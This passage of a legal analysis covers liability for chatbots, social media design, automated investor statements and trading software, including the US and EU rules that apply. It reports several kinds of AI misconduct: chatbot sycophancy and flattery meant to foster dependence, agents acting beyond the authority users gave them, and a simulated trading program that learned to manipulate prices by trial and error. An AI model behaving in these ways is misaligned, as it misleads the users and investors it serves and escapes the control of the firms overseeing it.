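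Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the decision as confirmation that courts are extending design-centred analysis from social media to AI systems. One trial judge's preliminary ruling is weak support for such a broad claim. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that such interim wins may either give plaintiffs false hope or encourage enough lawsuits to wipe out the AI industry.

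*Garcia* will not show which prediction is right, because no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the distinction between the app and its expressions. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) says the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

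### The social media trials of 2026

But juries have begun to judge the design of social networks. Thousands of people, school districts and public bodies are suing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, alleging that the companies designed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to make children use the apps compulsively.

The first of these cases to reach a verdict was brought by a 20-year-old woman in Los Angeles. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms and found each company's negligence a substantial factor in her harm. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, Good Morning America reports, assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. *Jury Returns Verdict Of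 $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. If the companies pay compensation in those shares, Meta owes a total of $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

The jury found the companies negligent, although people often call this a product liability verdict. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, had rejected the strict product liability claims in October 2023 because she did not consider the platforms products in the legal sense. The plaintiff therefore had to persuade the jury that the companies had been careless.

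Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed, and Google had earlier said it would appeal too (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

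Since then the companies have mostly paid to avoid verdicts. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes the second Los Angeles trial, of claims by two girls aged 16 and 18. TikTok and YouTube settled with both before it began. Meta settled with one girl days before jury selection and with the other during it. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the trial. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

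The largest sums have gone to the states. On 26 August, Meta ended a trial by settling with 47 states over teen addiction to its platforms. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives a single figure, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) and Claims Journal, with up to $18 billion, report maximums. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, since teenagers move between many apps. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in a separate trial had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in New Mexico's suit over its failure to protect young users from predators.

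Settlements show that companies will change a design when enough plaintiffs sue over it, though they do not establish that infinite scroll is a defect. The only Los Angeles verdict was $6 million, which Meta and Google could easily pay, but the same amount in each of 2,000 similar cases would total $12 billion.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated their complaints and used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the filings. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

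The design allegations resemble those against Meta. The states cite the models' sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user) and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted to make users dependent. Kentucky made a similar complaint about human-like design when it sued Character Technologies earlier in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls that suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

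But the October suits rest on consumer protection laws, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports, and their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it was not. This charge avoids most of the difficulties in this area. OpenAI's staff wrote the safety claims, so nobody has to decide whether ChatGPT's output is OpenAI's own statement, and the states don't have to establish that software is a product. The design matters as evidence that the safety claims were false. However, this approach reaches only companies that made such claims. A company with the same design that advertised its chatbot as an unreliable experiment could have a better defence.

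Florida went further and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026). State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* notes that the suit includes product liability and other tort claims as well as consumer protection claims. The suit may therefore force a court to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

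OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. All nine state cases are at an early stage.

### Are design claims really about content?

Companies object that these claims are really about content. They argue that nobody would become addicted to an infinite scroll of blank pages, so it must be the posts that hold users' attention. They also argue that Section 230 and the First Amendment would offer very little protection if plaintiffs could avoid them by calling a decision about what to show a "design".

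In *M.P. v. Meta*, the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 even though the plaintiff had called Facebook's ranking software a defective product.

The Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the clearest example of a claim that survives. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and some users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. Three young men died in a crash after one of them used the filter while their car was travelling at up to 123 miles per hour. Their parents' claim did not depend on the content of any message, and Snap could have removed the filter without deleting any messages.

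In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, applied similar reasoning to each feature separately, asking whether companies could fix the alleged defect without changing what they published. They could add parental controls, check ages properly and make accounts easier to delete, so she allowed claims about those features. She rejected claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote engagement, since fixing them would change how the companies published users' posts. But in the Los Angeles cases, Kuhl allowed claims about addictive features because the plaintiffs alleged that these features caused harm regardless of content. At trial, jurors were told not to consider the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen.

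Kuhl's answer is partly convincing. A feature can make any content harder to put down, just as a casino can make any slot machine harder to leave by removing the clocks. But a teenager who develops an eating disorder after watching thousands of videos about dieting has been harmed by both the videos and autoplay, and jurors can hardly separate the two harms just because a judge tells them to. Gonzalez Rogers's test is easier to apply, but it excludes the ranking goal, which may do more harm than a missing parental control.

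Neither answer transfers easily to chatbots. A social network's features are separate from its users' posts, but a chatbot's persona consists largely of words. When a chatbot says it is human, that statement is also part of its design. The free-speech objection is therefore stronger against a defect claim about the persona than against one about a missing age check.

One useful test is whether the injury would remain if the topic changed. If a chatbot keeps a child awake until four every morning with flattery and pleas to stay, the complaint is about design because the topic hardly matters. If a chatbot recommends a poisonous mushroom, the injury comes from what it said, and *Winter* is the obvious precedent. Mark Walters's complaint was also about content, in his case a false accusation, so a court would probably have applied defamation law even if his lawyers had called the lack of a source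 check a design defect. A design claim therefore fits pipelines that hurt people through how they work better than pipelines that publish falsehoods.

### The European directive

Article 4 of Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, expressly defines software as a product, which avoids much of the American argument over whether it is one. According to recital 13, this covers AI systems and applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

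Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive. The German cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the 1989 Product Liability Act, which limits a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect to €85 million. The directive doesn't allow such limits. If a country fails to enact the directive, an injured person normally can't sue a company under it. Courts must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the person may have a claim against the state. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older ones, so courts will apply both for some years.

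A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but judges decide what people are entitled to expect, regardless of what the actual users expected. Article 7 lists circumstances to consider, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is for. A chatbot for children would therefore have to meet a higher standard.

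The 1985 directive judged a product by its condition when the manufacturer put it into circulation. That works for a toaster, which the manufacturer can't change after selling it. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control of the product and can be liable for defects that appear during that time. It is also liable if it fails to provide an update that the product needs to stay safe. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has this control for as long as the service exists. A new model that gives worse advice than the old one could make the product defective, but the product is not defective merely because the company later releases a better version.

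Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Like California's AB 316, this stops a company from blaming the machine's autonomy, and it goes further because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

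A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The test refers to knowledge in the field, so a company can't use this defence just because it hadn't read the research. Developers who continue to update a model must also keep up with new findings, such as those on emergent misalignment. Member states may remove this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

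The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which would be nearly impossible without access to the company's records. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. American plaintiffs can get such evidence through ordinary discovery, but many European countries have had no similar procedure.

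Article 10 adds presumptions, which the company can rebut. The court presumes a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred; or
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it probably caused the damage, and the court presumes the rest. For example, if a model's developer hands over millions of test records and experts still can't explain why the chatbot told a diabetic to skip insulin, the patient could win by showing that such answers were common enough to make a defect likely. A company that had tested thoroughly would have evidence to rebut this, so companies have a reason to test even though liability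 is strict.

The patient would first have to overcome another objection, which is that information is not a product, as Recital 13 states. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the nature of the printed paper. Chatbot manufacturers will cite this case, and the new directive does not expressly settle the matter, but the comparison is weak. Unlike a newspaper, which only happens to contain advice, a chatbot has the function of producing answers, and a program that performs its function dangerously is defective in the ordinary sense.

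Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, except the product itself and things used only for professional purposes. The directive also covers the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes, such as family photographs deleted by faulty software.

Only natural persons can claim, and recital 24 excludes pure financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination as grounds for liability by themselves. Damage to reputation isn't a listed ground either. The publishing house that sued Google in Munich would have no claim, because it is a company and complained of lost reputation and business. A private person whom an AI Overview falsely called a fraudster would have a claim only if the accusation caused a recognized psychological illness, and would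 then have to answer the objection that information is not a product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims for damages, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims of false statements still have to rely on national tort law, with its different rules on attribution, fault and proof.

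## Who makes an automated statement or trade under securities law

Investors who act on a false statement usually lose only money. Product liability does not cover purely financial losses, and negligence law covers them poorly. Congress wrote the federal securities laws largely to address such losses. These laws apply to statements companies make to investors and to trades that mislead the market, both of which software now produces.

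The main federal anti-fraud provision is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Subsection (b) makes it unlawful to "make any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security. Subsections (a) and (c) prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices. The rule requires scienter, a culpable state of mind, so it does not cover honest mistakes.

### The maker of a statement

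Several people may help produce a statement, but subsection (b) covers only whoever "makes" it. The Supreme Court decided who that is in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, a 5–4 ruling on 13 June 2011. Janus Capital Management advised and administered the Janus mutual funds. The funds' prospectuses suggested that they would discourage market timing (trading quickly in and out of a fund at the expense of its long-term investors). Shareholders of the adviser's parent company alleged that the adviser had secretly allowed market timing and that they lost money when this became public.

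The Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. Gibson Dunn's *Janus Capital Group Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) explains that investors could not sue the adviser for drafting statements in the funds' prospectuses, because the funds, a separate legal entity with their own trustees, had made those statements. Justice Thomas compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts the words while the speaker controls what to say. Cooley's *Supreme Court Limits 10b-5 Liability to Companies and Company Officials Making Statements* also quotes the Court's view that attributing a statement to someone is "strong evidence" that this person, and nobody else, made it.

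Justice Breyer objected in dissent that dishonest managers could write a false prospectus and deceive an honest board. The board would then be the maker of the statement without intending to deceive anyone, and the managers who did intend to would not be its makers. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Curtails Ability of Plaintiffs to Hold Secondary Actors Liable* notes that private plaintiffs have no claim for aiding and abetting securities fraud, so investors could not sue the managers for helping. An automated pipeline makes this problem worse because the software that drafts the text has no legally relevant intent either.

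### Text that nobody approved

Suppose a listed company buys a pipeline that reads its accounts each quarter and posts a summary for investors on its website. One quarter, without anyone reading it first, the pipeline posts a summary that reports a profit of $40 million when the company lost $40 million.

The company is the most likely maker of the summary, because the summary appears under its name and the company could have held back, changed or deleted it. The test in *Janus* is who has authority over a statement, whether or not they use it. A company's press releases are still its statements even if the chief executive never reads them.

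The vendor resembles the adviser in *Janus*. Its software drafted the text, but the company decided to publish it. Even a vendor that ran the investor page would have a good defence, because the *Janus* adviser did most of the funds' daily work and the Court did not treat that influence as ultimate authority. The defence would be weaker if the vendor's contract barred the company from editing or delaying a summary.

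The company would have a poor argument that the summary has no maker. Its lawyers might say that authority over a statement includes authority over its content, and that nobody could exercise that authority over a sentence that did not yet exist. The argument is open because the Supreme Court has never considered a statement that no person approved. But the company could have checked the sentence before it was published and chose not to. If choosing not to check were enough to avoid being the maker, any company could publish whatever it liked to investors by having software release it.

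It is much less clear that any individual made the summary. The employee who wrote the instructions may have lacked the power to decide what the company publishes, and the executives who had that power may not have known how the pipeline worked. An investor could therefore have a good argument that the company made the statement but be unable to name anyone there who intended to deceive.

Some securities rules avoid the problem because they don't require intent. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material falsehood in the registration statement for a public offering even if it took every precaution. If a model added an invented customer contract to that document, the company would have to compensate investors for the resulting loss. Its directors could defend themselves by showing that they had investigated reasonably. The SEC can also use section 17(a)(2)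 of the same act, which requires only negligence and prohibits obtaining money through untrue statements when offering or selling securities. But a summary on a website is not part of a registration statement, and most courts do not let investors sue under section 17(a), so the shareholders who relied on the $40 million profit would probably have to use Rule 10b-5.

### Spreading a known falsehood

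Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed two prospective investors that a client had $10 million in "confirmed assets", although he knew the assets were nearly worthless. Faegre Drinker (2019) recounts that his boss had asked for the emails, supplied their central content and approved them. The federal appeals court in Washington therefore concluded that the boss was the maker of the statements under *Janus*.

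In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held six to two that Lorenzo had violated Rule 10b-5 anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lies and Schemes*, someone who knowingly sends investors a false statement can violate the provisions on fraudulent schemes without having made the statement. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Persons Who Do Not Make Misstatements Can Nevertheless* reports that Brett Kavanaugh had disagreed as an appeals court judge, because he thought a scheme had to involve more than helping to prepare someone else's misstatement. He did not take part in the Supreme Court's decision.

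*Lorenzo* matters for automated text once someone knows the text is false. If the company's investor relations manager notices the invented profit and has the software email the summary to analysts anyway, the manager has done what Lorenzo did, and it no longer matters who made the statement. The same could apply to a vendor that learns its software turns losses into profits for one type of account and continues sending the summaries to keep the customer happy.

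The decision does not cover people who don't know what the pipeline has written. The SEC could accuse them of aiding and abetting, a claim Proskauer notes is open to the government, but switching on a pipeline is not enough to prove it. The SEC would have to show that someone else broke the law and that the accused knowingly or recklessly helped.

### Adopting and helping to prepare other people's content

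Companies also show investors material that outsiders wrote. Under the SEC's 2008 guidance on company websites, such material can become attributable to the company through *entanglement*, if the company was involved in preparing the information, or through *adoption*, if it explicitly or implicitly endorsed or approved the information after publication. Adoption resembles the German doctrine of the same name, which also depends on how the content appears to readers.

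The guidance deals mainly with links. The SEC considers whether a link and its context would reasonably lead readers to infer that the company endorses the linked page. The more selectively the company links, the stronger that inference becomes. A list titled "Recent News Articles" that includes both favourable and unfavourable articles carries little risk. Linking to the only positive analyst report, without mentioning that all the others are negative, may imply endorsement even if the company notifies readers that they are leaving its website.

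For an automated news page, the choice of sources and ranking goal would matter more than the individual links. A company whose software collects every article mentioning it endorses none in particular, but if the software collects only articles with a high "positive sentiment" score, the company is choosing favourable coverage in advance, even though no employee chooses an article. The SEC gives a similar example of a company that takes articles only from bullish industry journals, and says the company should explain why it selected them.

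Disclaimers give companies little protection under the SEC's guidance. A disclaimer does not protect a company that links to information it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, is materially false. The SEC also considers it inconsistent with the securities laws for a company to make visitors to its blog or shareholder forum agree not to base investment decisions on what they read there. A company could easily attach the same terms to a chatbot on its investor relations page, and it would have a hard time explaining why the chatbot should be treated differently.

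Pipelines can also repeat old statements. The SEC does not treat a company as republishing an old press release merely because it remains accessible on the company's website. But if the company affirmatively restates the information, the anti-fraud rules apply again as of that date. A chatbot that puts last year's sales forecast from an archive into a new answer seems closer to restating it than to leaving it in the archive, particularly if the answer doesn't give the forecast's date.

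### Filters and rankings

In 2020 the SEC applied the same two concepts to investment advisers, the firms that manage people's money or advise them on investing it. The release explaining its new marketing rule contains perhaps the most direct rule on configuration in any area of law compared here.

An adviser may let the public comment on its website without becoming responsible for the comments. It may also edit them to remove profanity, spam, defamatory statements or unlawful material, or to correct a factual error, if it follows objective criteria set in advance and documented in its policies. The criteria must not be designed to favour or disfavour the adviser, so a policy of removing only negative comments about the firm would not qualify.

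If an investment adviser deletes or suppresses negative comments, or gives positive ones priority, the SEC attributes the comments to the adviser. The SEC reasons that the adviser has then changed other people's comments to market its business. The adviser is not responsible for the comments merely because a social media page allows it to sort favourable ones to the top, if it doesn't use that feature.

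Under the rule, the consequences of using a filter depend on its purpose, whereas Section 230 protects the removal of posts almost regardless of purpose. The rule also gives companies a reason to write down their criteria before the comments arrive.

The SEC was thinking of policies that people write and can read. A filter trained on examples of offensive comments is harder to classify, because the adviser sets it up in advance but may be unable to state the criteria it applies. Suppose an adviser receives 800 positive comments and 200 critical ones, and its filter removes 2% of the positive ones and 15% of the critical ones. Angry clients swear more, which may explain the difference. The adviser could check by reading the 30 critical comments that the filter removed. If the adviser found that half of them were polite complaints about fees and left the filter unchanged, the SEC could reasonably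 treat the suppression as deliberate from then on.

Ranking goals are riskier for the adviser. If the adviser has software rank comments by how many readers go on to open an account, the software will probably learn to put praise first. Nobody programmed it to favour positive comments, but the adviser chose the goal to win customers, and the SEC objects to that purpose.

Advertising rules for advisers generally exempt communications to a single person, but the SEC does not extend this exemption to bulk emails or "algorithm-based messages" that address each recipient separately but reach many people. It is less clear how this reasoning applies when a model writes a different text for every client. The messages probably still don't qualify for the exemption if they all make the same sales pitch in different words. An individual answer to a client's own question is more likely to qualify.

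The SEC dropped a proposed requirement that advisers review and approve every advertisement before publishing it. An adviser may therefore publish automatically generated advertisements that nobody has read, but it is as responsible for them as for any other. In an earlier case that the release cites, the SEC brought an action against BB&T Securities for negligently relying on another firm's inflated performance figures in its own advertisements, and an adviser that gave a model the same figures would have no better defense.

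### Intent in the design of a trading program

A program can use orders to give other traders a false impression, even though a trade is not a statement. In 2011 Michael Coscia, who ran a small trading firm, did this in futures markets. His software placed a small order that he wanted filled, such as one to buy, and then large orders to sell. The large orders made it look as if the price was about to fall, so other traders, many of them also using software, sold to him at a lower price. The program then cancelled the large orders and repeated the process in the opposite direction. The cycle took a fraction of a second, and Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

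The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits "spoofing", defined as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The trader Michael Coscia's computer placed the orders in his case, but prosecutors still had to prove that he intended to cancel them before execution. A jury convicted him, and in *United States v. Coscia* (2017) the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the conviction and his three-year prison sentence.

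The court inferred the intent from the program's design. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded in full. It also cancelled them if one of them began to trade, which makes no sense if the trader wants them filled. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Consistent with this, 35.61% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did.

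Coscia replied that ordinary traders also place orders that they plan to cancel under certain conditions. The court agreed, but thought that those traders are willing to trade unless something changes, while Coscia's program withdrew the large orders just as they were about to be filled. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on somebody having written the cancellation rules.

The SEC reasoned similarly in its October 2014 settled order against the trading firm Athena Capital Research. Nasdaq set closing prices in an auction at the end of each day and announced beforehand whether there were more buyers or sellers. If there were too many buyers, Athena agreed to sell them shares at the closing price and bought shares in the market to cover the sale. A program that Athena called "Gravy" saved much of this buying for the last two seconds, which pushed up the closing price Athena would receive.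 Between June and December 2009, the firm did this with thousands of stocks, often accounting for more than 70% of their trading in the final seconds.

The SEC found that Athena's trading was fraud under Rule 10b-5, citing the program's timing and internal emails about its effect on prices. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. As in *Coscia*, the people who chose the settings knew what the program would do to other traders, so it didn't matter that none of them had chosen an individual trade.

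### Duties of control

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, caused far more disruption than Coscia or Athena without intending to. It had installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated it. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the old function began sending orders and could not detect when it had bought or sold enough.

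While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

The SEC had no grounds to accuse Knight of fraud, but it did not need to prove fraud to enforce Rule 15c3-5. The rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to maintain controls and supervision "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Among other things, the controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes.

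The SEC identified several failures of this kind in its October 2013 order. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. Knight also had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old function there too. Knight settled and paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss.

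The SEC applied this kind of reasoning to models in its January 2025 settled order against Two Sigma, which manages investments with computer models that predict prices. By March 2019 at the latest, Two Sigma employees had recognized that too many people could change the models' settings in a database without approval. The firm did not properly fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

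Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that the firm had failed to adopt adequate policies, failed to supervise the researcher and breached its duties to clients. The SEC can establish each of these violations without proving intent. The case also covered a separate problem with the firm's employment agreements. In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged the researcher with fraud.

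| Case | What the software did | What the authorities had to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia (2017) | Placed large orders and cancelled them before they could trade | Intent to cancel the orders when placing them | Three years in prison |
| Athena (2014) | Traded heavily in the last two seconds of the day | Scienter | $1 million penalty |
| Knight (2013) | Sent millions of orders by mistake | Controls that were not reasonably designed | $12 million penalty |
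| Two Sigma (2025) | Made investments using settings that a researcher had altered | Negligence and inadequate supervision | $90 million in penalties, $165 million repaid |

The Two Sigma order is the most useful guide for companies that run learning models, because Two Sigma's staff identified the flaw more than four years before the firm addressed it. The case would have been much weaker if nobody had discovered the flaw. As with complaints about a chatbot's falsehoods, a record of a known problem protects the company only if somebody acts on it.

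### Supervising generated communications and agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* cites FINRA guidance under which a firm is responsible for everything it communicates, whether a person or software wrote it. Every communication must be fair and balanced and must not mislead. Under this approach, a brokerage firm cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its chatbot's statement has no maker.

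How much review the text needs under FINRA's rules depends on whether its audience makes it correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication. A written communication to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor, called a principal, generally has to approve it before use. Prior approval is workable for a brochure but not for a system that writes a new text for each reader.

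On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed relaxing this requirement by replacing approval before use with risk-based supervision (Mayer Brown, 2026). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives advances in generative AI as one reason. The comment period ended on 11 September, and any final change would need the SEC's approval. If the change goes through, a firm could publish low-risk text without reviewing it before release, but it would have to justify what it treats as low risk. The firm's supervision would then depend more on how it had configured its systems and less on a principal's signature.

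In the *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that such supervision include testing models for accuracy and reliability, storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and regularly checking outputs for errors. These suggestions aren't binding, but FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system.

According to the same section, AI agents may act beyond the authority the user meant to give them, their reasoning may be hard to trace, and a badly designed reward function may lead them to make decisions that hurt investors or markets. In January 2026, Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reported that member firms were beginning to explore several types of agent, including some that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, added that his observations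 created no new legal requirements.

FINRA has since become more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. According to that report, a quarter of member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year before. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs, and making clear who can shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. That last suggestion would rule out the trading agents Ruppert described, so firms that use them should expect to explain their decision.

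The SEC has relied mostly on existing rules. In 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The rule would have regulated ranking goals directly, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) reports that SEC examiners planned to check whether firms describe their AI accurately and have adequate procedures to monitor and supervise it.

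### Whose state of mind counts as the company's

For fraud, the SEC and private investors still have to prove scienter. A company has no mind of its own, so courts look for people whose state of mind counts as the company's, and they disagree about who those people are.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, takes a narrow view of whose state of mind counts as the company's. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), it considered only officials who had issued the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or language for it. Combining what different employees knew was not enough. The Sixth Circuit, in a 2014 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, also counted directors and senior managers who tolerated or recklessly disregarded a false statement after the company had issued it.

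Other courts sometimes allow investors to proceed without naming a guilty person. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. The court reasoned that somebody senior enough to speak for the company must have known this was false. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that investors could proceed this way but required a link between the employees who knew the truth and the statement.

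These approaches give different answers for the summary that reported a $40 million profit. In Texas, the investors would struggle because no official issued or approved the sentence. Their case would be stronger if someone had written an instruction to present every quarter as profitable, because that person would have supplied the language and, like Coscia, built the deception into the software. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the investors could also point to a finance director who read the summary a week later and left it online.

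The General Motors example helps plaintiffs less when a pipeline publishes the statement. An announcement about a million cars normally goes through many people, so somebody must have known it was false. A pipeline can publish an equally absurd figure without anyone seeing it, so the size of the error doesn't prove that a person was dishonest.

Under a strict pleading rule, investors must also allege facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation before they get access to the company's documents. A company that publishes through a language model always has an innocent explanation available, because such models are known to make mistakes.

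Recklessness is the best way around this. Courts usually describe it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, where the defendant knew of the danger or it was too obvious to miss. Suppose the company's tests had shown that the pipeline reported the wrong result in 8% of quarters, which makes the chance of at least one wrong result in four quarters about 28%. A finance director who knew this and still let the summaries go out unread would have ignored a known danger, especially since comparing one number with the accounts takes a minute. Recklessness is somewhat easier to argue here than actual malice in defamation, which depends on doubts about the particular statement. The argument fails if nobody ran the tests, unless the danger was obvious anyway.

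### Systems that learn to mislead

*Coscia* and *Athena* depended on people who had chosen a misleading method, but a learning system may arrive at one when given only a goal. In a 2020 simulation, Takanobu Mizuta, a researcher in Japan, built a trading program that improved its strategy by trial and error in an artificial market. He had not designed it to manipulate prices, but it learned to do so because manipulation was the most profitable strategy.

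If a real firm's program did this, prosecutors would have little evidence to show a jury. No programmer would testify about a decoy, and the program would contain no readable rule for cancelling orders at the last moment. The goal the firm chose, making money, would be lawful. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, has said that even recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. It can use other anti-manipulation rules that cover recklessness, but it would still have to show that the firm ignored some warning.

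The firm's position would change if it looked at the orders and saw that the program cancelled 99.9% of its large orders and profited just before each cancellation. It would then have much the same evidence used to convict Coscia. Leaving the program running would be a human decision, and a court could find intent in it. This gives a firm a reason not to look. Control duties help remove that reason, because a broker subject to Rule 15c3-5 can break the law simply by failing to monitor its orders.

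Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with market access, so a fund that trades through a broker has no duty under the rule, but the broker must have controls over the fund's orders. Penalties initially go to the government. Other traders who lost money to the program would generally need to prove scienter to recover it. So would investors misled by a generated summary, unless the summary was part of a registration statement.

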